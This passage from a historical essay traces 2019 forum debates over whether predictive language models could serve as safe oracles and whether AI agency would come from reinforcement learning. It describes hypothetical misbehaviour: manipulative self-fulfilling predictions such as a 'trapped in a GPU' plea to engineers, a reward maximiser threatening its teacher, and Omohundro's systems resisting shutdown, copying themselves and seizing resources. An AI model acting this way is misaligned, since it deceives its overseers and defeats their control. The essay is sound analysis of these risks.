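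One commenter agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but denied that anybody knew how to build one. A predictor often does better if it models its own effect on the world, so a strong successor to GPT-2 might well learn to do this. Byrnes then withdrew his claims that any program that does a fixed calculation on its inputs is self-unaware and that Solomonoff's predictor obviously is. That predictor works by choosing other programs, and the program it chooses might be self-aware.

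Another commenter pointed out that evolution has no self-knowledge and still produces creatures that preserve themselves and gather resources. Byrnes replied that some processes stumble on something useful and then repeat it, as populations of bacteria do, while other systems foresee an effect and act to get it, as people do. He was worried about the second kind. The commenter answered with a story about a program that maximizes the number of zeros in memory. It accidentally gets through a security hole, discovers the network, floods other computers with requests that return zeros, and finally fills the world with lethal radiation. The commenter admitted that this "involved a lot of luck", which makes the story a weak objection to Byrnes's distinction.

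A more useful criticism was that self-knowledge was the wrong thing to remove. A program is an agent if it chooses its text by the predicted consequences, and writing "I am running on this computer" into its memory makes no difference to whether it is one. Byrnes called this very reasonable. Two weeks later he described self-unawareness as "entirely unnecessary", and said that hiding information about itself from a system might even make it worse at modelling the world, since it helps to know how one came to believe something.

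He was still enthusiastic about prediction, and wrote in the same comments that once people found the right kind of network, self-supervised learning on the internet would go "all the way to AGI and beyond".

### The case for stopping at oracles

Byrnes published two posts on 7 August. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* took for granted that people could make a safe oracle and asked whether there was any point, given Branwen's argument that agents would outcompete it. Byrnes gave five replies:

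- People could ask the oracle how to build a better oracle, or a safe agent.
- However good safe AI becomes, someone will be tempted to build a stronger and less safe kind. The world will have to agree to stop somewhere, and it could stop at oracles.
- A rogue employee could probably turn a restrained agent into an unrestrained one by deleting some code. Converting an oracle might be harder.
- "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen" is a clearer rule for auditors to check than any limit on how much an agent may do.
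- Perhaps a solution only has to last until better thinking replaces it. (Byrnes hated this argument but thought there was some truth in it.)

The fourth reply is the most original, and critics attacked it. They argued that a person who officially approves every decision may have little real influence over any of them, and that in some work, such as high-frequency trading, the whole advantage comes from removing the person. They also argued that a company that had spent years improving its software would insist that the next upgrade was still narrow AI and outside the rule. Byrnes agreed that it hardly mattered which agreement was easier to enforce if nobody could enforce any of them.

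Another critic thought that making an oracle that was not secretly an agent was as hard as everything else in the field. Byrnes answered that this post did not address that question, though his other post did.

### Four constraints and a backward-looking argument

In *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, Byrnes saw two advantages in starting from a bare world-model instead of training an oracle by reward. First, people would not have to grade answers to questions they could not answer themselves. Second, a model trained on human writing would learn how people normally behave, so if someone asked how a human might cure Alzheimer's disease, it would tend to describe the sort of cure humans look for.

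He believed that the result would be safe, in the narrow sense that it would not plan towards effects in the real world, under four constraints:

1. The system only answers questions.
2. People ask only about imaginary situations that do not involve the system itself, such as how someone might design a better solar cell in a world without AGI.
3. Developers fix the training data and their order in advance, and stop all learning when training ends. The system cannot ask for more data, put questions to its users or run simulations.
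4. Questions and answers pass through the system's existing ability to fill in missing data, with some software around it, rather than through a new connection to its insides.

Byrnes suspected that some of these were stricter than necessary and that he might have forgotten others.

He then considered the objection that a system built to predict missing data would threaten or trick people into giving it files full of zeros. He answered that when the model makes a bad prediction, gradient descent changes it so that it would have been more likely to get that item right. A strategy for getting easier data later would not correct that prediction, so training does not favour it. If the model developed such a strategy by accident, later steps would be as likely to remove it as to keep it. This is a verbal version of the argument about the two-term gradient, in which ordinary predictive training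 leaves out the term that rewards a model for changing its data.

Byrnes expected the model to use any clue it could find. For example, if a computer took slightly longer to read a one than a zero, a model with access to the timing would learn to predict from it. He regarded this as an ordinary security flaw that engineers could fix.

A commenter thought the proposal left out search. The commenter argued that a network probably doesn't already contain a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Finding one takes many logical steps, and a deep search may return a surprising answer that meets the request but does terrible harm. A model that only continued text would repeat what people had already said about curing the disease, even if it "understood" more. Byrnes replied that searching through a world-model need not be more dangerous than searching a document for a word, and that people could ask follow-up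 questions about any proposed drug. He agreed that the gap between what a model knows and what it says is a hard open problem. He suggested putting a special marker on the 50 most insightful journal articles ever written, then putting the same marker in front of a question.

### Pyrite, hematite and the reversal

Thirteen days later, Byrnes published *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* and added a note to the earlier post saying he was now less confident in its argument about training. The new post dropped the third constraint. Byrnes asked what would happen in an "interactive environment", where a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or on its internal states. He thought people would almost certainly put predictors into such environments.

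In his main example, researchers ask a system to complete a sentence naming a promising material for solar cells. They then immediately train it on journal articles about whatever material it names, so that it can handle more detailed questions. The goal is sensible, but the procedure makes the system's next input depend on its last output.

Byrnes assumed that the system looks ahead. To predict the word after "I bought", for example, it has to choose between "a" and "an", which depends on the word after that. A good predictor might therefore compare several possible continuations of a text, pick the most coherent one, and predict the next word from it. Suppose the system is choosing between the answers "pyrite" and "hematite", and has learned that articles about its answer will follow. If articles about pyrite tend to be nonsense and articles about hematite are clear, the hematite continuation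 is more coherent. The system then answers "hematite" partly because of what it will read afterwards, which makes the prediction manipulative even though no part of the system was designed to manipulate anyone.

A commenter called interstice replied that a consistent set of probabilities does not behave like this. As an invented example, suppose the system gives pyrite a probability of 0.6 and hematite 0.4, and considers 1,000 equally likely articles about pyrite but only 100 about hematite, because clear writing is easier to predict.

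| | Pyrite | Hematite |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Possible articles | 1,000 | 100 |
| Probability of the answer followed by one particular article | 0.0006 | 0.004 |
| Probability of the answer followed by any article about it | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If the software picks the most probable complete text, it picks one about hematite, which is nearly seven times as probable as any text about pyrite. If it draws a word at random according to the model's probabilities, as interstice recommended, it names pyrite 60 percent of the time, regardless of the articles that could follow. Any particular article about pyrite is improbable, but some article about pyrite is to be expected after the answer "pyrite".

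Byrnes conceded the point in an update to the post ("OK I agree, yes it's illogical"), but he still thought a practical system might make the mistake. In a second update he described the mistake more generally. Suppose a system assigns X a high probability and Y a low one, then learns that X causes Y. It should normally raise its estimate of Y. If it lowers its estimate of X instead, its prediction about X has come to depend on X's consequences. People often do this, for example when they reject a forecast because its consequences sound bizarre. Byrnes expected an advanced predictor to get this right more often than chance, but he could not see how to guarantee that it always would.

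This was a substantial concession, since Byrnes had started with a system that seemed bound to drift into manipulation and ended with one that might sometimes reason badly. The rest of the solar-cell problem depended on how a system searches for an answer and how software selects its output. GPT-2 gives a probability for each next word, and interstice observed that even much simpler networks represent a consistent distribution over whole texts in this way. Byrnes had in mind a "vaguely brain-like" algorithm that nobody had built, so the two were partly discussing different systems.

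### "Help I'm trapped in a GPU"

In Byrnes's other example, the interaction is accidental. Engineers watch a system's predictions while it learns. The system learns to predict that if it outputs, as a prediction, a message saying it is trapped in a GPU (the kind of chip that runs neural networks) and needs an input of zero, a sympathetic engineer will feed it zeros. It then has to continue a sentence that begins "Today, the EU passed a law". It could predict something about corn subsidies, or it could predict the plea for help, which is almost certain to be wrong but would be followed by a long run of zeros that would be very easy to predict.

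Suppose, using invented numbers, that ordinary text has a loss of 3 per word, so that 100 words about the law have a total loss of 300. The plea might have a loss of 50 and each of the 99 zeros after it a loss of 0.01, for a total of about 51. A system that compared total losses, and predicted that the plea would work, would choose the plea. Byrnes thought this was more likely to happen in the middle of a very confusing file, where the system had no good ordinary prediction.

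Against this, interstice argued that gradient descent never makes that comparison, because nothing in the process adds up future losses. If a model predicts a law about potatoes and the text has one about corn, training makes "corn" more probable. The plea lowers accuracy at the point where it occurs, so training discourages it and whatever led to it, including any high-level idea. A predictor that influenced its own data might still settle at a fixed point, but it would be the one training reached first, not the one with the lowest loss. Armstrong's simulated oracle that was unaware of its own influence behaved this way.

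Byrnes replied that he had made the same argument a few weeks earlier and still sympathised with it, but no longer thought that training had to reward manipulation for it to arise. Manipulation could be a side effect of habits that training does reward. A system predicting the next frame of a television broadcast benefits from recognising that a commercial break has started, which is also a prediction about the next few minutes. It also benefits from looking for patterns everywhere, possibly including in its own processing, and from choosing the context that best fits everything it knows. He argued that these habits together might lead a system to choose the plea even though no step of training had ever favoured it.

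The two did not fully agree in the end. Interstice accepted that manipulative predictions could be a problem in principle but said that they did not seem to occur in recent systems. The evidence they had favoured interstice, who was describing a known training method, while Byrnes's argument needed several plausible habits to combine in one particular way. Another commenter asked what goal the system would be manipulating people *towards*. Byrnes said that he wasn't sure and kept changing his mind, but his best guess was that it would steer towards data it considered typical. It is hard to call such predictors goal-seeking without being able to name the goal, yet the post had warned that they might act like "manipulative goal-seeking agents".

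### Remedies and a homework problem

Byrnes sorted the possible solutions into four groups.

| Remedy | How it might work | Byrnes's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the system from learning that its outputs affect its inputs | Fix the data in advance, or reset the system between an output and the data that result from it | Probably feasible for what it learns from experience; much harder if it works out the connection by reasoning |
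| Stop that knowledge from affecting predictions | Limit how far ahead the system thinks | Feasible for planned interactions, very hard for accidental ones |
| Keep the system out of interactive environments | Train it in a sealed bunker on encrypted data, then use the finished model as an oracle | Promising, unless it leaves traps in its own world-model |
| Build an agent with good goals instead | Solve the problem that oracles were supposed to avoid | A last resort |

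A system that learns about the world will also learn about AI. It may read how people use such systems and infer that its own outputs have effects, even if they have never had any. Removing every mention of AI from the training data seemed "utterly impossible" to Byrnes. He still liked the idea of a system that could not connect its knowledge of the world to its own workings, but he had not found a way to define it precisely.

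He also asked his readers, "Does this happen with modern Transformer-based language models? Under exactly what conditions?" (A Transformer is the type of network used in GPT-2.) He said he did not know the answer and asked for an experimental proof. A reduced version of GPT-2 was available, so the request was practical, but nobody in the thread reported running the experiment.

### Whether a self-fulfilling prophecy needs a self

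In October the researcher Abram Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine. John Maxwell (2019) replied two days later in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*. He argued that a machine like this would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, because a learning algorithm treats data about itself like any other data. He called such a machine a dualist. Its model of the world might include a device that makes accurate predictions, but the machine would not regard that device as itself.

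Maxwell compared it with a stock analyst who believes that a company's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that the column would make investors sell, which would make it wrong, and so looks for a column that will still be true after people have read it. Maxwell argued that this search is an extra step. A plain predictor passes its data through its model and reports the result, even if reporting it will make it wrong. He offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain clearly enough how such a machine might still go wrong.

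Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, disagreed about the default. He argued that machine learning favours simple models. A model that needed to predict its own behaviour could hold the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes predictions and once in its picture of the world. He thought sharing one copy would be simpler, and that a model that did so would in effect have recognised itself. Maxwell answered that a predictor has no more automatic insight into its own workings than people have into their brains, and is in the position of an aspiring neuroscientist. Hubinger thought this was an odd reason for comfort, since human neuroscientists are agents with their own goals. They did not settle the question, and no one had a model to test it on.

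Maxwell's exchange with Lukas Finnveden was more productive. Maxwell was thinking of a model trained on a fixed collection of situations and outcomes, while Finnveden imagined one that makes forecasts, waits for events and learns from the results. Finnveden thought the second arrangement would select models that found self-fulfilling answers. Maxwell said it sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden agreed, but warned that developers might set up such a system while believing they were doing ordinary supervised learning.

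Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher, showed that a predictor can drift into self-fulfilling prophecies without any self-model. In her example, if the machine predicts A, then A happens 99 percent of the time and B happens 1 percent of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The machine does not know that its predictions matter. It assumes that B has some constant probability, estimates it from experience, and predicts B with that frequency. If it predicts B with frequency *f*, then B actually happens with frequency

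*f* + 0.01(1 − *f*)

At *f* = 0.5 this is 0.505, so experience pushes the estimate up slightly. This happens at every frequency below 1, and the machine ends up always predicting B without ever comparing A with B or preferring either one.

The prize went to a commenter called Bunthut, whose example shows how a machine could make manipulative predictions without recognising itself. Suppose the machine falsely believes that the metal box on its owner's desk, which is in fact the machine, always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how carefully the owner protects them, which depends on the box's prediction. According to the machine's theory, the box will give the lowest probability that would confirm itself, because a worried owner will buy paper and then paperclips.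 The machine gives that probability because it will be correct once given, and this makes its false belief about the box true.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that removing self-knowledge would not be enough to prevent self-fulfilling prophecies. A machine whose world model includes *any* infallible predictor may end up at a fixed point if it keeps revising its forecast until the parts agree. Users can also cause the problem by repeatedly asking the same question and giving the machine its previous answer, until the answer stops changing. Two machines without self-knowledge could do it together if each received the other's predictions. Maxwell's main suggestion was to ask what would happen if people ignored all such predictions and took no action. While explaining this in the comments, he noticed that it did not always work either, since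 a machine could make one part of its forecast more plausible by making another part less so. He paid Bunthut $110, including $10 of interest for paying late.

### How many people were listening

These discussions were small. Maxwell's prize thread has 25 comments from six people, including himself. Byrnes's post on self-supervised learning seems to have attracted two commenters, and the sequel three. Byrnes's four posts from that summer later had between 18 and 30 points each from LessWrong users' votes. Maxwell's prize post had 19, while Demski's parable had 342. The readers who voted for the parable were clearly willing to think about dangerous predictors, at least when the idea was presented in a good story.

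Commenters tended to think the subject was important and overlooked. Byrnes had called it neglected, and one reader agreed, adding that self-supervised learning was "much more likely to lead to AGI than reinforcement learning". The same reader thought this was probably good for safety and that the main danger was "daemons", an older name for unwanted optimizers inside a model. Interstice had made an argument similar to Byrnes's GPU example a few months before and remarked that the idea had been "proposed and forgotten a few times" on the forum. Byrnes had not known about the earlier posts, and interstice had missed some too. This is quite good evidence that the subject had no settled literature, because people who cared about it could not easily find earlier posts.

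Forum debates preserve doubts and mistakes that published papers usually leave out. Byrnes, for example, left his mistakes in place and added corrections beside them. The dates of the posts also show that some people in AI safety took GPT-2 seriously in 2019. But the threads cannot show how common their opinions were, because the participants chose to take part, and someone who thought language models were a dead end had little reason to read a post about their safety, let alone comment on it. The comments also do not show what researchers spent their working days on. Hubinger, Demski and Kosoy all worked on AI safety, but they could have replied to Maxwell while pursuing almost any research programme.

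### Why Byrnes moved on

Byrnes returned to the subject in June 2021 with *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. By then he called his first post "bad", and credited its commenters with taking him from "very confused" to "somewhat confused". He had added a note at the top of his post on self-supervised learning saying that he was no longer excited about the direction. He now thought that AGI probably needed reinforcement learning and that prediction alone would not get there, though he noted that others disagreed. He had become interested in predictors as one component of a larger system that also planned and learned from rewards. He thought this system would be dangerous by default, and that proving the predictor safe would be only a tiny step towards making the whole system safe.

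By 2021 he was also less worried about manipulative predictions. In 2019 he had wanted an "iron-clad guarantee" that a predictor would have no incentive to manipulate, but the pyrite problem seemed to rule one out. He now listed manipulation among many possible reasoning errors, and expected a system to stop making this error as it learned to check its own thinking. He put more weight on the difference between predicting and what he called postdicting, or guessing something that has already happened. By this definition GPT-3 learned from postdiction, since people had written its training text beforehand.

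Even postdiction can go wrong if people secretly act on the guesses. Byrnes imagined investors watching a model as it learns from share prices. When the model predicts a rise, they buy, which pushes the price up. When it predicts a fall, they do nothing. Its predictions of rises therefore come true more often than its predictions of falls, and it gradually stops predicting falls. Giving the model information about the investors' actions would let it learn the real cause of the rises.

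Byrnes had briefly believed that predictors might be both safe and sufficient for AGI. He left the subject because he stopped believing they might be sufficient, and his reasons had little to do with thinking them harmless.

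## The expectation that agency would come from reinforcement learning

Byrnes decided that AGI would need reinforcement learning later than many researchers, who had assumed it all along. Some wrote it down as a forecast, others built it into their definition of intelligence, and a few disputed it before 2020, so their forecasts can be checked against what happened.

The expectation combined several beliefs, any of which could be wrong even if the others were right. Someone might expect powerful AI to pursue goals however people train it. They might also expect reinforcement learning to give it general abilities, such as understanding language. And they might expect a system to behave like an agent only if it had learned to do so through rewards.

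### Intelligence defined as action

At a conference in Memphis in March 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to achieve it. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he added that he did not care whether people built it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, even a chess robot would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off, and would copy itself to other machines and steal resources.

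Omohundro argued that a system with a goal has a reason to remove its own faults, including inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove every such weakness until it behaved like the rational agent of economic theory, with a utility function that it would protect from change.

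Each step of Omohundro's argument needs a system that already prefers some outcomes to others. A model may give the word "ground" a probability of 0.4, but that is not a preference, so his definition excludes it. Besides giving this definition, he predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful system would converge on the design it describes. His reasoning did not involve reinforcement learning.

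It was central to AIXI, the ideal agent that Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about in 2012. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, joined Solomonoff's method of prediction to decision theory, which says how to choose actions when the probabilities are known. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gave the result in one line. At step k, with a lifetime of m steps, AIXI takes the action

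aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−length of q)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum covers every program q that would produce a given series of observations (o) and rewards (r) in response to AIXI's actions, and it gives shorter programs more weight, as in Solomonoff's predictor. The square brackets contain the sum of future rewards. The alternating sums and maxima then average over the possible outcomes and pick the best action at each step until the end of AIXI's life.

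Suppose AIXI has one action left and only two programs fit its history. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the right lever gives a reward of 3 and the left gives nothing. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Solomonoff's predictor would stop there, but AIXI also uses the probabilities to calculate each lever's expected reward. This is 0.8 for the left lever and 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left one.

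In AIXI, prediction is one half of intelligence, and its purpose is to gain reward. Hutter wrote in 2012 that most of the machine learning community was not interested in general intelligence, and that reinforcement learning was the field with ambitions to build it. He also expected a pure reward maximiser to do things such as manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. The best working approximation of AIXI at the time learned simple games such as Pacman by trial and error. It combined tree search with context tree weighting, the prediction method that Legg had mentioned in 2008.

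The same article has a paragraph on an idea much closer to a language model. In 2006 Hutter had started a contest to compress part of Wikipedia, reasoning that good compression requires good prediction and that an ultimate compressor of Wikipedia would have to "understand" all human knowledge. He called compression a promising path to AGI, so the work that did most to define intelligence as reward-seeking also included a proposal to reach it by predicting text.

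### Branwen's case for agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* defends most thoroughly the expectation that agency would come from reinforcement learning. Gwern Branwen has kept revising the essay since 2016, adding remarks on GPT-3 and GPT-4, so not all of it counts as a forecast. Its main arguments concern money and learning.

The economic argument is that people who approve a machine's decisions slow it down, and the delay matters more as the machine improves. Suppose a person takes one second to approve a decision that a program takes nine seconds to reach. Removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If the program's time falls to a tenth of a second, removing the person saves 91 percent. Branwen's examples include high-frequency trading and "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first the human players chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 they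 were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

Branwen also thought that people want results more than advice. For example, a driver who asks for a route wants to reach the destination. YouTube switched from a system that predicted the next video to one trained by reinforcement learning, and in 2019 the work's lead author called the change the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. The new system steered users by taking into account how a recommendation would affect what they did later, which ordinary predictive training does not do.

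Karnofsky had assumed that a tool could be as intelligent as an agent, differing only in the last step, where it would report its answer instead of acting on it. Branwen replied that choosing actions also makes a system better at learning. If a drug is toxic above some unknown dose between 0 and 1, and each test shows whether one dose is toxic, finding the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 tests at random doses. A learner that chooses its own doses can halve the remaining range each time by testing its midpoint, and finish in about ten. For an acceptable error ε, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to log(1/ε).

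Branwen found similar choices at every level of a neural network:

- during a calculation, which parts of the input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing;
- during training, which examples to use and how much to change the network after each one;
- in collecting data, what to ask for next;
- in design, how many layers the network should have and how to connect them;
- in the outside world, which experiments to try.

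Some skills may be impossible to learn from a fixed collection of data. If a robot arm moves at random, it will almost never pick anything up, so a record of its movements contains no successes to learn from. An agent can repeat its most promising attempt and build on it. Branwen also offered what he called a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer, and will then perform as well as the tool. (He added that it needs enough data to learn when to do this.)

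He concluded from this that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". Elsewhere in the essay he says more cautiously that every *sufficiently hard* problem becomes one, and that reinforcement learning is rarely the best solution.

The argument about learning uses the word "action" very broadly. Branwen counts attention, the mechanism by which a network concentrates on parts of its input, as a kind of agency. GPT-2 relies heavily on attention, but it learned to use it through ordinary gradient descent on word prediction, and attending to a word affects nothing outside the calculation. If attention makes a system an agent, GPT-2 was already one, and its success would support Branwen's argument no matter how it behaved. But attention is irrelevant if an agent has to choose its outputs for their expected effects. The trivial proof has a different weakness. It compares the best possible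 agent with the best possible tool without considering which of them people can afford to train.

The robot arm is also a poor analogy for models trained on text. Its random movements include no successes for a predictor to learn from, but people have filled the internet with proofs, repairs and recipes that worked. A predictor trained on that text can therefore learn from other people's trial and error without doing any of its own.

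### The cake and the cherries

Yann LeCun gave the opposing view at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in December 2016. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning was the bulk, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. In February 2019 he replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised". The slides in LeCun (2017), *A Path to AI*, show that he was comparing how much information a machine receives:

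| Type of learning | Part of the cake | What the machine predicts | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Cherry | An occasional reward | A few bits for some samples |
| Supervised | Icing | A label or a few numbers supplied by people | 10 to 10,000 bits per sample |
| Unsupervised, later self-supervised | The cake itself | Any hidden part of the input | Millions of bits per sample |

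LeCun's figure of millions of bits was for video, but the comparison works for text too. At a perplexity of 22, each word carries about 4.5 bits, so a 1,000-word article provides about 4,500 bits. Winning or losing a game provides at most one bit, however long the game lasts. LeCun (2019), in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*, gave examples of how much play programs needed as a result. One program needed the equivalent of 83 hours to reach a level on Atari games that people reach in 15 minutes, and another needed the equivalent of 200 years for *StarCraft*.

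Researchers at DeepMind answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries. At NIPS in 2017, Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed the picture and described Hindsight Experience Replay, a method for learning more from failed attempts. If a robot tries to push a block to one place and the block ends up in another, the method treats the second place as though it had been the goal, so the robot still learns something from the attempt.

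More bits are not necessarily more useful, and LeCun himself described the millions of bits as "unreliable" on his slide. Most of the detail in a video is irrelevant to any task, whereas a reward always concerns the task. Branwen raised the same objection when he wrote that a learner needs the right data rather than more data. Only large experiments could show whether learning from large amounts of mostly irrelevant information would produce general abilities.

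LeCun expected powerful AI to be an agent, not a pure predictor. The 2017 slides describe an AI that acts to minimise a cost and uses a world model to simulate the results of its actions before taking them. Part of the cost would be a fixed "safeguard" and part would come from learning what its human trainers value. The abstract of the 2016 NIPS talk *Predictive Learning* calls predictive models a necessary component of planning and reinforcement learning. LeCun therefore agreed with Hutter that powerful AI would be an agent, but disagreed about where most of its learning would come from.

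### Agency as an optional product

Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute went further and questioned whether an advanced AI system had to be an agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) collected documents he had circulated among safety researchers since December 2016. He proposed that AI would develop as a growing set of services, including the service of developing new services. People would automate the tasks of AI research one by one, so the technology as a whole could improve itself without any single system rewriting its own code. Drexler treated agents as one class of product and wrote that "agency is optional".

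Drexler's example of a safe service, a translation system, resembles a language model. The system could train on unlimited text, acquire deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, and still only translate. He saw no reason why this knowledge alone should lead to strategic behaviour. He still expected many risks, including services that strengthen bad actors and applications that people find addictive.

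Drexler expected broad abilities to come from combining many systems that each had narrower abilities. Developers instead trained one large network on a wide range of data and found that it could translate, summarise and write code. He also thought that general-purpose agents would offer "no compelling value" over services. Companies later built agents, but the sale of coding agents does not prove him wrong, because he counted stable agents with limited tasks as services.

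In November 2016, Christiano wrote about "prosaic" AGI, which people would build by known methods without discovering anything new about how intelligence works. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of this happening, and that it should be the largest focus of alignment research. Researchers could start work on it immediately because they already knew roughly what such a system would look like.

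Christiano expected that people would most likely use rewards to train a superhuman system of this kind, since other methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. His example was an automated company that learned to maximise profit and ended up manipulating governments. This reasoning led those who accepted it to study existing machine learning and, within it, systems that learn from reward.

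### What safety researchers assumed in late 2019

*A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, a forum post from late 2019, is an example of this expectation after GPT-2. The post argued that developers who train a system safely from scratch will fall behind those who use the best available training. Developers who start with the best training and try to make the system safe afterwards may already have created a mesa-optimizer that resists the change. The post's example of the best training was a population of giant networks evolving in a collection of video games, reaching the level of a dog, then a chimpanzee, then a person with an IQ of 80.

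A commenter who appears to be Evan Hubinger thought the dilemma might not arise, because language modelling alone was probably enough for a competitive system. He argued that language contains enough structure for a model to learn all the high-level thinking one could want, and that the first advanced system would mainly need to help build the next one, which it could do without fine control of a robot. Another commenter, apparently Christiano, doubted that predicting natural text or human demonstrations would be competitive.

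John Maxwell, who was still arguing for harmless predictors later that year, objected that "most people in AI safety seem to assume RL is the thing". He called reinforcement learning a fad with hardly any commercial uses. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* replied that critics could have said the same about neural networks twenty years earlier, when older methods had many more uses. It was a good reply, and in hindsight neither side had a reliable way to tell which method would win.

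After learning that prominent AI researchers expected AGI to come from unsupervised learning, the author edited the post to allow that predicting text might reliably produce non-agents. In a later update, the author wrote that this had turned out to be "true enough in practice" and that the original doubts had been too strong.

Maxwell's remark about "most people" is one participant's impression. The rest of the exchange supports it to some extent, because someone who had thought carefully about competitive AI chose video games as the natural example. But in the same exchange, a leading theorist of mesa-optimizers bet on language models. The field had no single view, though one assumption was more common than the others.

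### The forecasts against events

By late 2026 the forecasts had fared as follows:

| Forecast | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction will supply most of what a system learns | LeCun | Held, but text worked before video did |
| Users and markets will turn tools into agents | Branwen | Held |
| Agents will be more intelligent than tools | Branwen | Held for systems that start as predictors; failed as an account of where general ability would come from |
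| Agency is optional | Drexler | Held for what people can build; developers often choose to add it |
| Broad ability will come from combining narrower systems | Drexler | Mostly failed |
| Known methods may be enough for AGI | Christiano | Held so far |
| Powerful systems will converge on self-protection and the pursuit of resources | Omohundro | Depends on experiments with trained models |

The expectation was most clearly wrong about where general ability would come from. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do some arithmetic after predictive training alone, while the most impressive systems trained with reinforcement learning at the time played games. LeCun was right about this, and Pachocki's account of training in 2026 supports him. However, LeCun's slides devoted far more space to images and video than to text, and in October 2019 he noted that filling in blanks "works great"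 for language and only "so-so" for images.

Agency did not have to wait for reinforcement learning either. Software can turn a predictor into an agent with a simple loop:

1. The software gives the model a text containing a goal and a list of commands.
2. The model continues the text with a likely next command.
3. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text.
4. The loop starts again from step 2.

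This is close to the "master" program that Jaan Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011. In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI offering access to GPT-3, someone connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it run by itself.

Google's PaLM-SayCan, from 2022, did something similar with a robot. The language model estimated how well each of the robot's skills fitted an instruction, and a separate program estimated how likely the skill was to succeed in the robot's current situation. The robot multiplied the two estimates and used the skill with the highest result. For example, if someone asks it to clean up a spill, "wipe the table" may fit the request slightly better than "find a sponge", at 0.6 against 0.5. But if the robot has no sponge, wiping has perhaps a 0.1 chance of success and finding a sponge 0.8. The products are 0.06 and 0.40, so it looks for a sponge. The language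 model had learned only to predict text. Reinforcement learning had a smaller part, in estimating what the robot could do.

These early agents were unreliable. AutoGPT, a popular 2023 program that ran a language model in such a loop, disappointed many people who tried it. A model trained to predict text about other people's projects can propose a sensible next step, but this training does not penalise it for losing track after fifty steps of its own, whereas training that rewards finishing the task does.

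The leading laboratories later added reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's summary of the training data for Claude Opus 5 show. Neither document separates the effects of prediction from those of reward, so the exact contribution of each remains uncertain. Prediction clearly came first, though, and Branwen had described a precedent for this order. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which made it about as good as a professional, and then became superhuman by playing against itself.

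### Who was right about tools

The 2023 forum post *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* asked whether Karnofsky or Branwen had been right. One commenter, fairly describing the order of events, credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Branwen was winning in the end because companies were turning these models into agents as fast as they could.

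Other comments discussed what sort of agents language models were. In 2017 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had described a machine that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room, because more water makes it slightly more probable that the cauldron is full. A commenter on *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* pointed out that ChatGPT usually takes such requests in the ordinary sense, and expected a robot run by a similar model to do the same. Another thought the model had learned what people mean by their requests through imitation. The first commenter accepted that deception and the pursuit of power remained valid concerns. But Soares's story was meant to show how hard it is to give a general system any common-sense goal, and models trained on text made this easier than the story had suggested.

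Branwen defended his forecast in a separate discussion the same year. A critic had complained that language models showed surprisingly little agency for their intelligence, and that no alignment theorist had predicted this. Branwen answered that they showed an enormous amount of agency. He said that they write plans without being asked, that they can control robots, and that people had started connecting them to tools as soon as it was possible. The critic replied that a model will use a tool if someone provides it, but shows no wish to change the world and stops after answering.

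Branwen had good evidence that models could pursue a goal someone gave them, but the critic was asking whether they had goals of their own, which is what Omohundro's forecast requires. Examples of useful behaviour do not show whether models have such goals.

Part of Branwen's defence made his forecast harder to test. He described language models as reinforcement learning agents whose training data came from the behaviour of other agents, and his revised essay counts imitation as a form of reinforcement learning. Yet the same essay calls AlphaGo a "pure supervised-learning Tool AI" during the stage when it learned to predict human moves, which is the same kind of training as predicting what people write. If both count as reinforcement learning, no success of prediction could be evidence against the claim that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems.

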